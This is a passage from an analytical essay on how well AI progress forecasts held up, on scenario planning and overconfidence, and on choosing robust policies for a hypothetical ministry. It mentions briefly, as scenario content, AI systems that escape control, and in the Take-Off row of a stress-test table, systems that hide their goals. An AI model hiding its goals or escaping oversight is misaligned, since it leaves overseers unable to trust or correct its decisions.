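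Some of the central forecasts were also less impressive than they look. The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, but it combined answers given before and after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. People who answered earlier were about 30% too low, and those who answered later were about 10% too high.

The SWE-bench forecast was too high, but flaws in the benchmark may be part of the reason. Epoch AI thought only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that had not seen the answers would struggle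 to score much above 84%, so a forecast of 88% was too high even if the forecasters had judged AI's coding ability correctly.

Revenue was the clearest underestimate. Many respondents assumed it would grow two to three times a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion was also too low because it used an OpenAI figure that was several months old. Epoch AI calculates that $6.4 billion would have been a better baseline, but tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains a small part of the error.

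The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, which average 0.26, very slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. However, three questions that all depend on one company's decisions are weak evidence of how well the respondents forecast.

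### Early results from LEAP

LEAP's questions extend as far as 2040, and few have been resolved. Several of its forecasts for 2026 already look too low.

In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

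The gap is less striking when counted in problems solved. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained fifteen problems, and that each of the four leading models at the time of the survey had solved one. The median forecast therefore meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 58%. The panel's forecast was probably too low, but this result alone is not enough to tell by how much.

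The time horizon forecast also looks too low. The median expert had forecast 3.4 hours at 80% reliability for the end of 2026, and the figure had already reached 3.1 hours by May. The forecast could still turn out right, but only if progress almost stopped for seven months or if METR could not measure longer time horizons.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed his own forecasts as a LEAP panellist and those of other groups. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his ranges, and the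 other two predicted slower progress than occurred.

He blames two habits. He often settled halfway between the old trend and the new one, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He also read benchmark scores too literally. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a two-point rise can matter more than it appears to.

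The largest miss Todd reports comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from a foundation. If the solution is valid, the estimate was almost three decades too late, but Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

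### Forecasts that were too fast

A different selection of forecasts gives almost the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, it had settled five of the eleven. The only correct one was the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. The other four all overestimated the pace of progress. They were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

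People remember bold predictions, so a collection of famous ones will include many that were too ambitious. A panel's median is almost bound to be cautious, because the boldest answers cannot move it far. Todd finds that company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen. That rule works for the cases he picked, but it would not have made the prediction about radiologists accurate.

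A count of successes is hard to interpret without probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if the forecaster had given each event a 20% chance, but poor if the forecaster had given each an 80% chance. The editors could also raise the rate next year by making easier predictions.

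### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario with dated numbers can also be scored on its pace relative to events. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, so by this measure events moved at about a third of the scenario's pace.

When a forecast's target has not been reached, a grader can compare the actual gain with the predicted one. In the scenario, AI's best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, so the actual gain was 2.5 of the predicted 13 percentage points, or 19%.

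The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores fifteen predictions for 2025 and concludes that events moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, a rapid final phase begins about 21 months after its publication, at the start of 2027. If events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, this phase would begin after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), at the end of 2027.

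The 65% figure depends heavily on how the group combined the fifteen results. Seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group averaged within each category first so that computing power would not dominate, which gave between 58% and 66%. That choice is reasonable and gave the authors a less favorable score, but another grader could defend 84% with the same data.

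Individual results were mixed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the story's $18 billion. The 80% time horizon advanced at 104% of the pace in a central forecast from the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph the group originally published, because the graph contained an error. People can disagree about which forecast counts as the prediction.

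In August 2026 the same team regraded the story and put the pace at 70% to 90%, up from 65%. Some of the change came from grading a different set of predictions. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* explains that the team removed old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the story had been furthest ahead of events on SWE-bench. The team also removed predictions about computing power, which had been more accurate. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that AI progress sped up in 2026.

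#### What the authors' own grades leave out

Forecasters who grade their own predictions know what they meant, and in this case they also published a spreadsheet and admitted embarrassing errors. But they also decide which sentences count as predictions and how to read the vague ones. For example, they graded the story's passage about AI systems in 2025 functioning "more like employees" as fairly accurate, while AI Forecast Ledger marked the very similar claim about agents joining the workforce as a failure.

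Some predictions were also too easy to be a useful test. The authors concede that one long passage, on how companies train AI to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. Other predictions have no solid outcome to compare with. To judge the prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research, the authors compared one of their own estimates with another. They found that events were behind the story, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025.

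Using a single pace also assumes that events are unfolding as they do in the story, only more slowly, and often they weren't. The story gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the authors now put the real lead at zero to two months, a difference that a slower timeline doesn't explain. The story also has the Chinese government merging its AI companies' work in mid-2026, which the authors accept has not visibly happened.

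The pace also doesn't directly test what the authors expected, because their median forecasts were later than the story's dates. If events had kept up with the story exactly, those medians would have been too late. The grades don't cover the period of the claims that made *AI 2027* famous, about AI automating its own research and then escaping control.

Kokotajlo's earlier story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a good reputation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called it "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years it described, but that verdict comes from Kokotajlo's co-author Scott Alexander, who was introducing their joint work. The story is also widely known partly because it succeeded. If a hundred people had written such stories in 2021, one or two would probably look prescient by luck, and people would still be reading those.

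*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* is an outsider's assessment of an influential 2024 essay that predicted AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. It leaves that prediction open, but rejects the essay's claim that secret algorithms would give American companies a durable lead, because Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. Like *AI 2027*, the essay was more accurate about the speed of the technology than about the competition around it, although two storylines are too few to establish a pattern.

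### From benchmarks to jobs and general AI

The tournament's four AI results seem like overwhelming evidence against the superforecasters. If the four were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 for the whole set, or about 1 in 32,000. The experts' probabilities would imply a chance of 1 in 500, which is about 65 times higher.

But the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. In the extreme case, where one common cause decided all four, the chance of the whole set could be as high as that of its least likely member, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The experts' advantage then shrinks to a factor of less than four. The right figure is between these extremes, probably nearer the second. Epoch AI likewise notes that scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because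 they reflect one underlying ability. Five correlated benchmarks in one year therefore provide little more evidence than one or two independent tests.

Large samples can also hide errors in a particular field, so a good overall record does not guarantee good AI forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some of the most consequential areas.

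From 2022 to 2026, panels of experts and superforecasters usually expected AI's benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. Forecasters who followed AI closely and looked only one year ahead made smaller errors. Planners have reason to suspect that a panel's median forecast for a benchmark is too low, at least while the recent trend lasts.

Extending this to jobs is much harder. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of American work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. LEAP's median forecast for 2030 is 18%. If the share keeps rising by 1.7 percentage points a year, as it did from late 2024 to late 2025, it will reach about 14% in 2030, below the median, but if it keeps growing by the same proportion each year, it will reach about 33%, far above it. One early miss isn't enough to show which pattern will hold. AI can also assist with work without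 replacing the people who do it. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and he reports that there has been none, despite the benchmark results.

Forecasts of real-world measures have missed in both directions. The forecasters who came close on most benchmarks for 2025 underestimated AI revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. Benchmarks tend to consist of tidy tasks with clear feedback, while real-world measures depend on buying decisions, laws and habits.

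Forecasts of when general AI will arrive also depend on how much ability the forecaster thinks it requires. Two people can agree on every benchmark score for the next five years and still predict dates for general AI that are decades apart, because one of them thinks the benchmarks leave out most of what makes a person employable. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The small difference favoured those who expected it later and could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was likewise uncorrelated with beliefs about the long-term risks to humanity.

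More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he says so, the result will count heavily against the superforecasters. If he doesn't, it will hardly distinguish the two groups, because the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.0001 and the experts' 0.0081.

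## Whether scenario exercises reduce overconfidence

Advocates of scenario planning argue that it reduces overconfidence, because someone who has worked through several futures should be less certain of any one of them. But a good scenario is also a vivid story, which may make readers more confident that the future it describes will happen. Few experiments have tested which effect is stronger.

### How narrow people's ranges are

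The people who forecast AI progress for 2025 gave 80% ranges that contained the outcome about 77% of the time. In experiments, most people do much worse. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for low and high estimates of quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The ranges contained the truth far less often than people said they would, and in some cases were only 40% as wide as good calibration required. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range that narrow will contain the true value only about 39% of the time.

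Expertise doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence much. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) note that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego about both the technology industry and the university, so each group knew one subject well and the other badly. On the subject they knew, people's ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower. These effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. A ministry that hires an AI specialist may therefore get a better central estimate but no more reliable a range.

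### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

A scenario can increase overconfidence by adding detail. Two events together can't be more probable than either one of them, but people often judge as if they could be, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the chance of an event in 1983, while others estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. Tversky and Kahneman had given a similar task to 245 Canadian students that April.

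| Who answered | Event alone | Estimate | Event with a cause | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and relations are suspended | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood | 3.1% |

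The estimates are geometric means. Each person saw only one version of an event, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the results don't show which group was further from the truth. The forecasters who saw only the diplomatic break may have forgotten that an invasion could cause one. If so, their 0.14% was too low, and the more detailed version reminded the other group of a real possibility, as scenario planners hope their scenarios will.

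People can judge a detailed description more probable than a simpler one even when they see both. Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman, Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, but 85% of the students chose it. In another group, asked which description they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose it. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still rated the detailed description as more probable.

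The effect is stronger when the details are linked. In another test, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the man over 55 and the man who had had a heart attack were two unrelated people.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judging how likely two events are to happen together are drawn towards the easier question of how likely the second would be if the first happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 1% chance and thinks an invasion would have a 40% chance of ending diplomatic relations. The probability of both is 1% × 40%, or 0.4%. But the 40% comes to mind more easily, because the forecaster only has to picture the invasion and ask what would follow. This pulls the estimate for both events upwards.

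They also found that adding a cause tends to raise the estimate when the cause is plausible but not obvious. They think the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. If so, readers of AI storylines may be especially prone to this error, since many will not have thought of a step such as AI automating its own research until the story describes it.

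Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but warned against using them as the main way to judge probability. Besides the conjunction fallacy, they noted that scenarios make an outcome reached by one sequence of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. The ministry's officials can easily tell a story in which its new system arrives on schedule. It could arrive late because of a court case, a failed test, a supplier's bankruptcy or dozens of other things, none of which makes a convincing story alone.

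### Experiments with several scenarios

Scenario planners would reply that they use several contrasting scenarios to avoid this. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports a literature search that found only three experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgement, all with students. Two of these measured confidence, and their results were opposite.

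*Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) found that using scenarios reduced MBA students' confidence in their forecasts. The students forecast quantities related to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and put a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges. This was probably an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. However, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the experiment had no control group. Students who answer the same questions again after an exercise about uncertainty may widen their ranges only because they think they are supposed to.

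Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, used a control group. Phadnis and colleagues report that psychology undergraduates in the study forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population five decades ahead, and that those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because only one experiment had a control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their subjects. Another possible reason is that Schoemaker measured the width of ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence in a single figure. Both results could be right, since a student who has just read about birth rates and migration may feel better informed about her population forecast and still put a wider range around it.

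#### Freight experts and thirty-year investments

Phadnis and colleagues ran their own tests at three workshops for American transport agencies. The participants were company executives, government planners and other specialists who make long-term investment decisions for a living. They judged investments in roads, railways and ports over the next thirty years before seeing any scenario, after working through one, and again after hearing about all the scenarios used that day.

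At a port, experts answered yes or no to each of 15 possible investments and rated how sure they were. After they worked through a single scenario, 71% of their judgements changed. Where an expert's group found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements were more favourable than before, compared with 47% across all investments. Where the group found it wasteful, 69% were less favourable, compared with 53% overall. The organisers assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the advice the experts gave depended partly on chance. But the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so the link between those ratings and the changed judgements may be partly circular.

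Hearing about the other scenarios did not make the experts less confident overall. Their average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% at the end, even though about 70% of individual judgements had changed. At a state transport department, experts called 46% of their judgements "highly certain" both before and after. Some experts had become more confident and others less, and the changes cancelled out. There was no control group, so it is hard to know how much the judgements would have changed anyway. It is also impossible to say whether 81% was too high, because it will take decades to see how the investments turn out.

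The judgements that experts were most certain about changed least. At the port, only 37% of the judgements that experts had called certain changed after one scenario, about half the rate for all judgements. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because someone who is already certain can't become more certain. The result is still discouraging if a one-day exercise is meant to help the most overconfident participants.

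The scenarios did seem to affect the kind of plan people preferred. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy committed the agency to specific projects, and the most flexible only set money aside for that type of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, and the combined share for the two most flexible strategies rose from 20% to 34%.

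This is the most encouraging result for scenario planners, because an organisation can benefit from keeping its options open even if nobody's stated confidence changes. But the experts had read in the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was and had just spent a day hearing how the future might vary, so they may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for. The statistical tests also treated 351 pairs of recommendations as independent although they came from only 27 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

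Even a balanced set of scenarios can distort judgement. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Their forecasts depended on whether they had also seen the opposite scenario. This makes little sense, because describing a boom doesn't change what would happen in a recession. An official might think that AI could decide 40% of benefit claims in a slow-progress scenario, then lower this to 30% after reading a take-off scenario, despite learning nothing new about slow progress.

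### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

Imagining more futures can make each one seem more likely. In exercises that Philip Tetlock described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts thought of more ways each possible outcome could happen. They raised their probabilities so much that the totals exceeded 100%, even though only one outcome could occur.

Suppose the ministry's second adviser, who gave a 55% chance that AI would be able to decide routine claims by the end of 2030, writes a detailed story for each possible period and then estimates the probabilities again. The new estimates are invented.

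| When AI can decide routine claims | Before the stories | After the stories | Scaled to total 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2030 | 55% | 65% | 46% |
| 2031–2040 | 35% | 50% | 36% |
| After 2040, or never | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| Total | 100% | 140% | 100% |

The middle column is impossible, but the last is a valid forecast and is less confident than the original. The most likely outcome has fallen from 55% to 46%, and the least likely has risen from 10% to 18%. The new forecast may well be better if the adviser was overconfident, but if the original was well calibrated, the stories have made it worse, and the ministry may now spend too much on preparing for a future without the technology.

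Schoemaker proposed that scenario planning works by using one bias to counteract another. Overconfident people neglect unusual outcomes, and a vivid story makes such outcomes seem more likely than they are. The two errors can partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size. A planner can't tell from the scenarios alone whether the revised forecast corrects the original or overcorrects it.

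The number of stories about each outcome also matters. If the adviser had written three stories about AI arriving by 2030 and none about it not arriving by then, the exercise would probably have reinforced the original 55% estimate. A scenario set is therefore more likely to reduce overconfidence if it includes good stories about outcomes its readers consider unlikely.

### How much the rest of the research adds

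The third student experiment, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), looked at other benefits. It tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated their own decisions, and people who have worked hard on a decision may rate it highly for that reason alone. Neither result shows whether the students' probabilities became more accurate.

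Evidence from companies is harder to interpret. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may have more time and money for such exercises. Phadnis and colleagues also note that Schoemaker, whose articles on scenario planning were the most cited in the field, called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal" in 2004.

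Reviewers of the literature have made similar complaints. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most publications explain how to do scenario planning and assert that it works, but rarely have a robust way to show how the features they recommend make a difference. The European Environment Agency said it reviewed 52 studies evaluating scenarios because there was little research on scenario planning and its influence, and so little guidance on how to improve scenarios and get policymakers to use them. Abdelwahed and colleagues (2026) wrote that the evidence is mixed on whether scenario planning counters biases.

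No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading AI scenarios improves or worsens people's calibration. LEAP could run one cheaply, because its panellists already give percentiles for questions that will resolve on known dates. The organisers could ask a randomly chosen half of the panel to read GO-Science's five scenarios before forecasting and the other half to read them afterwards. Both halves would face the same outcomes, so an unusually surprising year would not favour either. The comparison would show whether the scenarios widened people's ranges. It would also show whether the wider ranges were more accurate, which none of the experiments on confidence described here established.

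### Running an exercise with these effects in mind

Until somebody runs such a test, officials in the ministry's own exercise should write down their ranges before they read any scenario, and again afterwards, so that the scenarios do less harm. It is difficult to recover what somebody thought before they read a persuasive story. With both sets of ranges on file, the ministry can later check which was closer to events.

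How officials state their ranges also matters. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a test of a four-step method in which experts give a realistic low figure, a realistic high figure and a best guess, and then say how sure they are that the truth lies between the limits. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but substantially less so than in previous studies. Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers, so it may also help to ask officials whether AI will be able to decide claims by the end of 2030, and how sure they are.

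Officials should start with different scenarios, because the freight experts' views shifted towards whichever scenario they had worked through. The ministry could assign scenarios at random and collect written judgements before the groups discuss them. This would also show how much the judgements depend on which scenario each official read.

When assigning probabilities, it helps to start with the simplest version of an event. If an official gives a 20% chance that two suppliers will control the market in 2030, any scenario in which those suppliers also ration access can have at most a 20% chance. To estimate the scenario's probability, the official can multiply the 20% by the probability of rationing if the two suppliers did control the market. If that probability is 30%, the scenario has a 6% chance.

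The ministry should list outcomes that exclude one another, add a row for "none of these", and check that the probabilities total 100%. If they come to 140%, officials should revisit each estimate before scaling the figures down. Scaling corrects the total, but an outcome with an especially vivid story will still have too large a share.

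## Choosing plans that work in several futures

Even with probabilities that total 100%, the ministry has to decide how much computing power to buy and how many case workers to train. Officials can test each plan in every scenario and improve it before they commit money.

### Stress-testing a policy

GO-Science recommends stress-testing, in which officials test a policy against each scenario, record where it fails and amend it. GO-Science's *Futures Toolkit* describes a workshop of about two hours for up to sixteen people. Each group imagines that its scenario has come true and marks the policy as robust, redundant or in need of modification. The groups may not change a scenario to make the policy look better. A policy that works in every scenario can go ahead. If it works only in some, officials can amend it or keep it as a contingency plan, and if it works in none, it needs revising.

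Suppose the ministry plans to let AI decide routine claims from 2029 and to halve its number of case workers by 2030. Officials might mark the plan as follows.

| Scenario | Mark | What happens to the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Will not work | The systems still need people to step in |
| Open Frontier | Modify | Fraudsters use freely available AI to submit false claims |
| Augmented Growth | Modify | People stay involved in most decisions |
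| Transformation Economy | Modify | The systems work, but unemployment brings many more claims |
| Take-Off | Will not work | The systems hide their goals, so nobody can trust their decisions |

The ministry could amend the plan by keeping its experienced staff until the system has passed a trial on real claims, adding fraud checks, and buying the right to extra capacity if claims rise. The amended plan might work in the first four scenarios but probably not in Take-Off, where the ministry would need a separate plan to run the service without AI.

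The Environment Agency's *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) describes an exercise of this kind. In two hours, 21 officials tested statements of intent, such as real-time monitoring through networked sensors, against four scenarios for wireless technology in 2030. Each of four groups judged two statements in two scenarios and noted which events might force a change. The agency then sorted the statements by robustness and decided which to implement and which to modify. But with only about five people in each group, one confident person could have determined several of the judgements.

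The marks can be ambiguous. The toolkit's lowest mark is "redundant", while GO-Science's blank form for the exercise, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), uses "will not work". Officials should record which they mean, because a policy that nobody needs in a slow-progress future wastes only its own cost, while one that fails in a rapid-progress future may leave people without their benefits.

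People also tend to find that a policy they favour passes the test. GO-Science warns facilitators about groupthink and defensiveness, and New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) lists confirmation bias as a limitation of the method. DPMC suggests asking what might break the policy, and including people from outside the team can also help. GO-Science calls a single workshop "rough and ready" and expects complex policies to need several rounds. Some exercises take longer. A Canadian think tank and the Privy Council Office spent a full day on the scenarios in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

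### Testing a policy inside one detailed storyline

This kind of stress test places a policy in a future that has already arrived, so it can miss problems that come up along the way. In October 2025, Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a more demanding test in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. In this test, a policy's supporters try to write a plausible storyline in which it makes the world better. At each step they ask what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interests.

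Writing out a scenario can reveal missing steps. When the AI Futures Project was drafting a story in which America and China agree to pause AI development, the writers realised that neither country could check that the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed their view of what governments should do now.

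Their main example of a policy that fails is liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. At the fork in *AI 2027*, a Chinese competitor is two months behind, and the leading American company has to decide whether to keep using a system it may be unable to control. A liability law might have prevented some risky product launches earlier in the story, but it would help little with this choice.

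Supporters of liability can reply that they are worried about a different future, in which criminals misuse AI and the courts still work, or that liability was only meant to solve part of the problem. Turner and Kokotajlo accept both replies. For a partial measure, they suggest imagining a future in which it matters, then asking how likely that future is and how much the writer had to contort the main story to reach it.

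In scenario scrutiny, a writer who controls the plot can give a favoured policy the dates, politicians and technical breakthroughs it needs. A policy can also fail in one storyline but work well in more likely futures. Turner and Kokotajlo say that anchoring on one story may be the biggest risk, and they recommend policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. They treat a successful storyline as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. The method is therefore better at finding gaps in a plan than at showing that the plan is good.

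Readers of the proposal objected that governments do not reliably follow their interests, and that a story can assume someone has the authority to pause AI development when nobody does. The AI Futures Project answered the first objection by saying that a plan can depend on a leader acting against their incentives, as long as its supporters can explain why the leader would. The second objection is a good reason for the story to name the official or institution that makes each decision.

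### Expected value and regret

Neither kind of test is enough to choose between plans that each do well in different scenarios. Suppose the ministry is considering three plans. It could wait until the technology is proven, build flexible capacity with a small contract that it can expand, or commit fully by buying all its 2030 computing power now. The payoffs below are invented points. The weights of 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress come from LEAP, where they were expected shares of votes, so they are only illustrative here.

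| Plan | Slow progress (28%) | Moderate (49%) | Rapid (23%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 10 | 4 | −40 | −4.44 |
| Build flexible capacity | 7 | 7 | −8 | 3.55 |
| Commit fully | −5 | 5 | 10 | 3.35 |

The expected value is the average payoff, weighted by probability. For flexible capacity it is

0.28 × 7 + 0.49 × 7 + 0.23 × (−8) = 3.55

This is slightly more than for full commitment, so a planner who trusts the weights will build flexible capacity.

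A planner who doesn't trust the scenario probabilities can use regret, which is the difference between a plan's payoff and the best payoff available in the same scenario. In the rapid-progress scenario, flexible capacity loses 8 points and commitment gains 10, so flexible capacity has a regret of 18.

| Plan | Slow progress | Moderate | Rapid | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 50 | 50 |
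| Build flexible capacity | 3 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Commit fully | 15 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the best plan is the one whose largest regret is smallest, which is full commitment. The two rules give different answers because only expected value uses probabilities, and rapid progress is the least likely scenario. Full commitment would still be the best plan under minimax regret even if rapid progress had a 1% chance.

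Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding a bad plan to the list can change the recommendation. Suppose an official proposes selling the ministry's existing computers, which would bring 14 points if progress is slow, −10 if it is moderate and −60 if it is rapid. Nobody would choose this plan, but it raises the best payoff in slow progress from 10 to 14, so commitment's largest regret rises from 15 to 19. Flexible capacity's largest regret stays at 18, so it becomes the recommended plan.

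Planners can combine the rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate study, averages over uncertain numbers within each model but keeps model structures separate, because experts disagree about how likely each structure is to be right. It then ranks policies by their largest regret across 100 combinations of model structure and numbers. The ministry could likewise use probabilities for computer prices, which have a track record, and regret for questions such as how courts will rule.

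#### Why the range of estimates matters

The 3.55 and 3.35 in the table are so close that a small change in the weights reverses the ranking. Let r be the chance of rapid progress, and keep the other two weights in the ratio 28 to 49. The expected values are then

flexible capacity: 7 − 15r

full commitment: 1.36 + 8.64r

These are equal when r is about 24%, one percentage point above the central figure. If experts' estimates of r range from 15% to 35%, they fall on both sides of 24%.

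| Chance of rapid progress | Flexible capacity | Full commitment | Better plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 4.75 | 2.66 | Flexible, by 2.09 |
| 23% | 3.55 | 3.35 | Flexible, by 0.20 |
| 35% | 1.75 | 4.39 | Commitment, by 2.64 |

The choice of plan hardly matters at the central figure, but choosing the wrong one costs at least ten times as much at either end of the range. The decision therefore depends on an unresolved disagreement between the experts. A minister who sees only the 23% will miss this and think the analysis supports flexible capacity.

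A wide range doesn't always matter this much. If the estimates ran from 2% to 20%, flexible capacity would be the better choice throughout, and the ministry could choose it without waiting for the experts to agree. A range matters when it includes the probability at which the best plan changes, and how much it matters depends on how much worse the wrong plan would be on either side of that point.

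If the ministry has to choose today and is willing to average the estimates, only the average affects the expected values. But the ministry can also use the range to work out how much it would gain by settling the disagreement first. Suppose 15% and 35% are equally likely to be the right estimate. If the ministry chose now, it would use the average of 25%, commit fully and expect 3.52 points. If it could learn which estimate was right before choosing, it would expect 4.57. Research that settled the question in time would therefore be worth up to about one point.

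### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

A planner can work through three scenarios by hand, but may miss failures that happen only when several things go wrong together. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes Robust Decision Making, a RAND method that uses computers to look for such combinations. Analysts run a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. They use statistics to find what distinguishes the futures in which it fails, then amend the plan and test it again. The method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions (Lempert, 2025, *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*).

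Their main example is a water agency in Southern California, whose 2005 long-range plan left out climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures that varied six uncertain factors. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the futures. The failures came from three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain or snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and climate change affecting imported water more than the agency expected.

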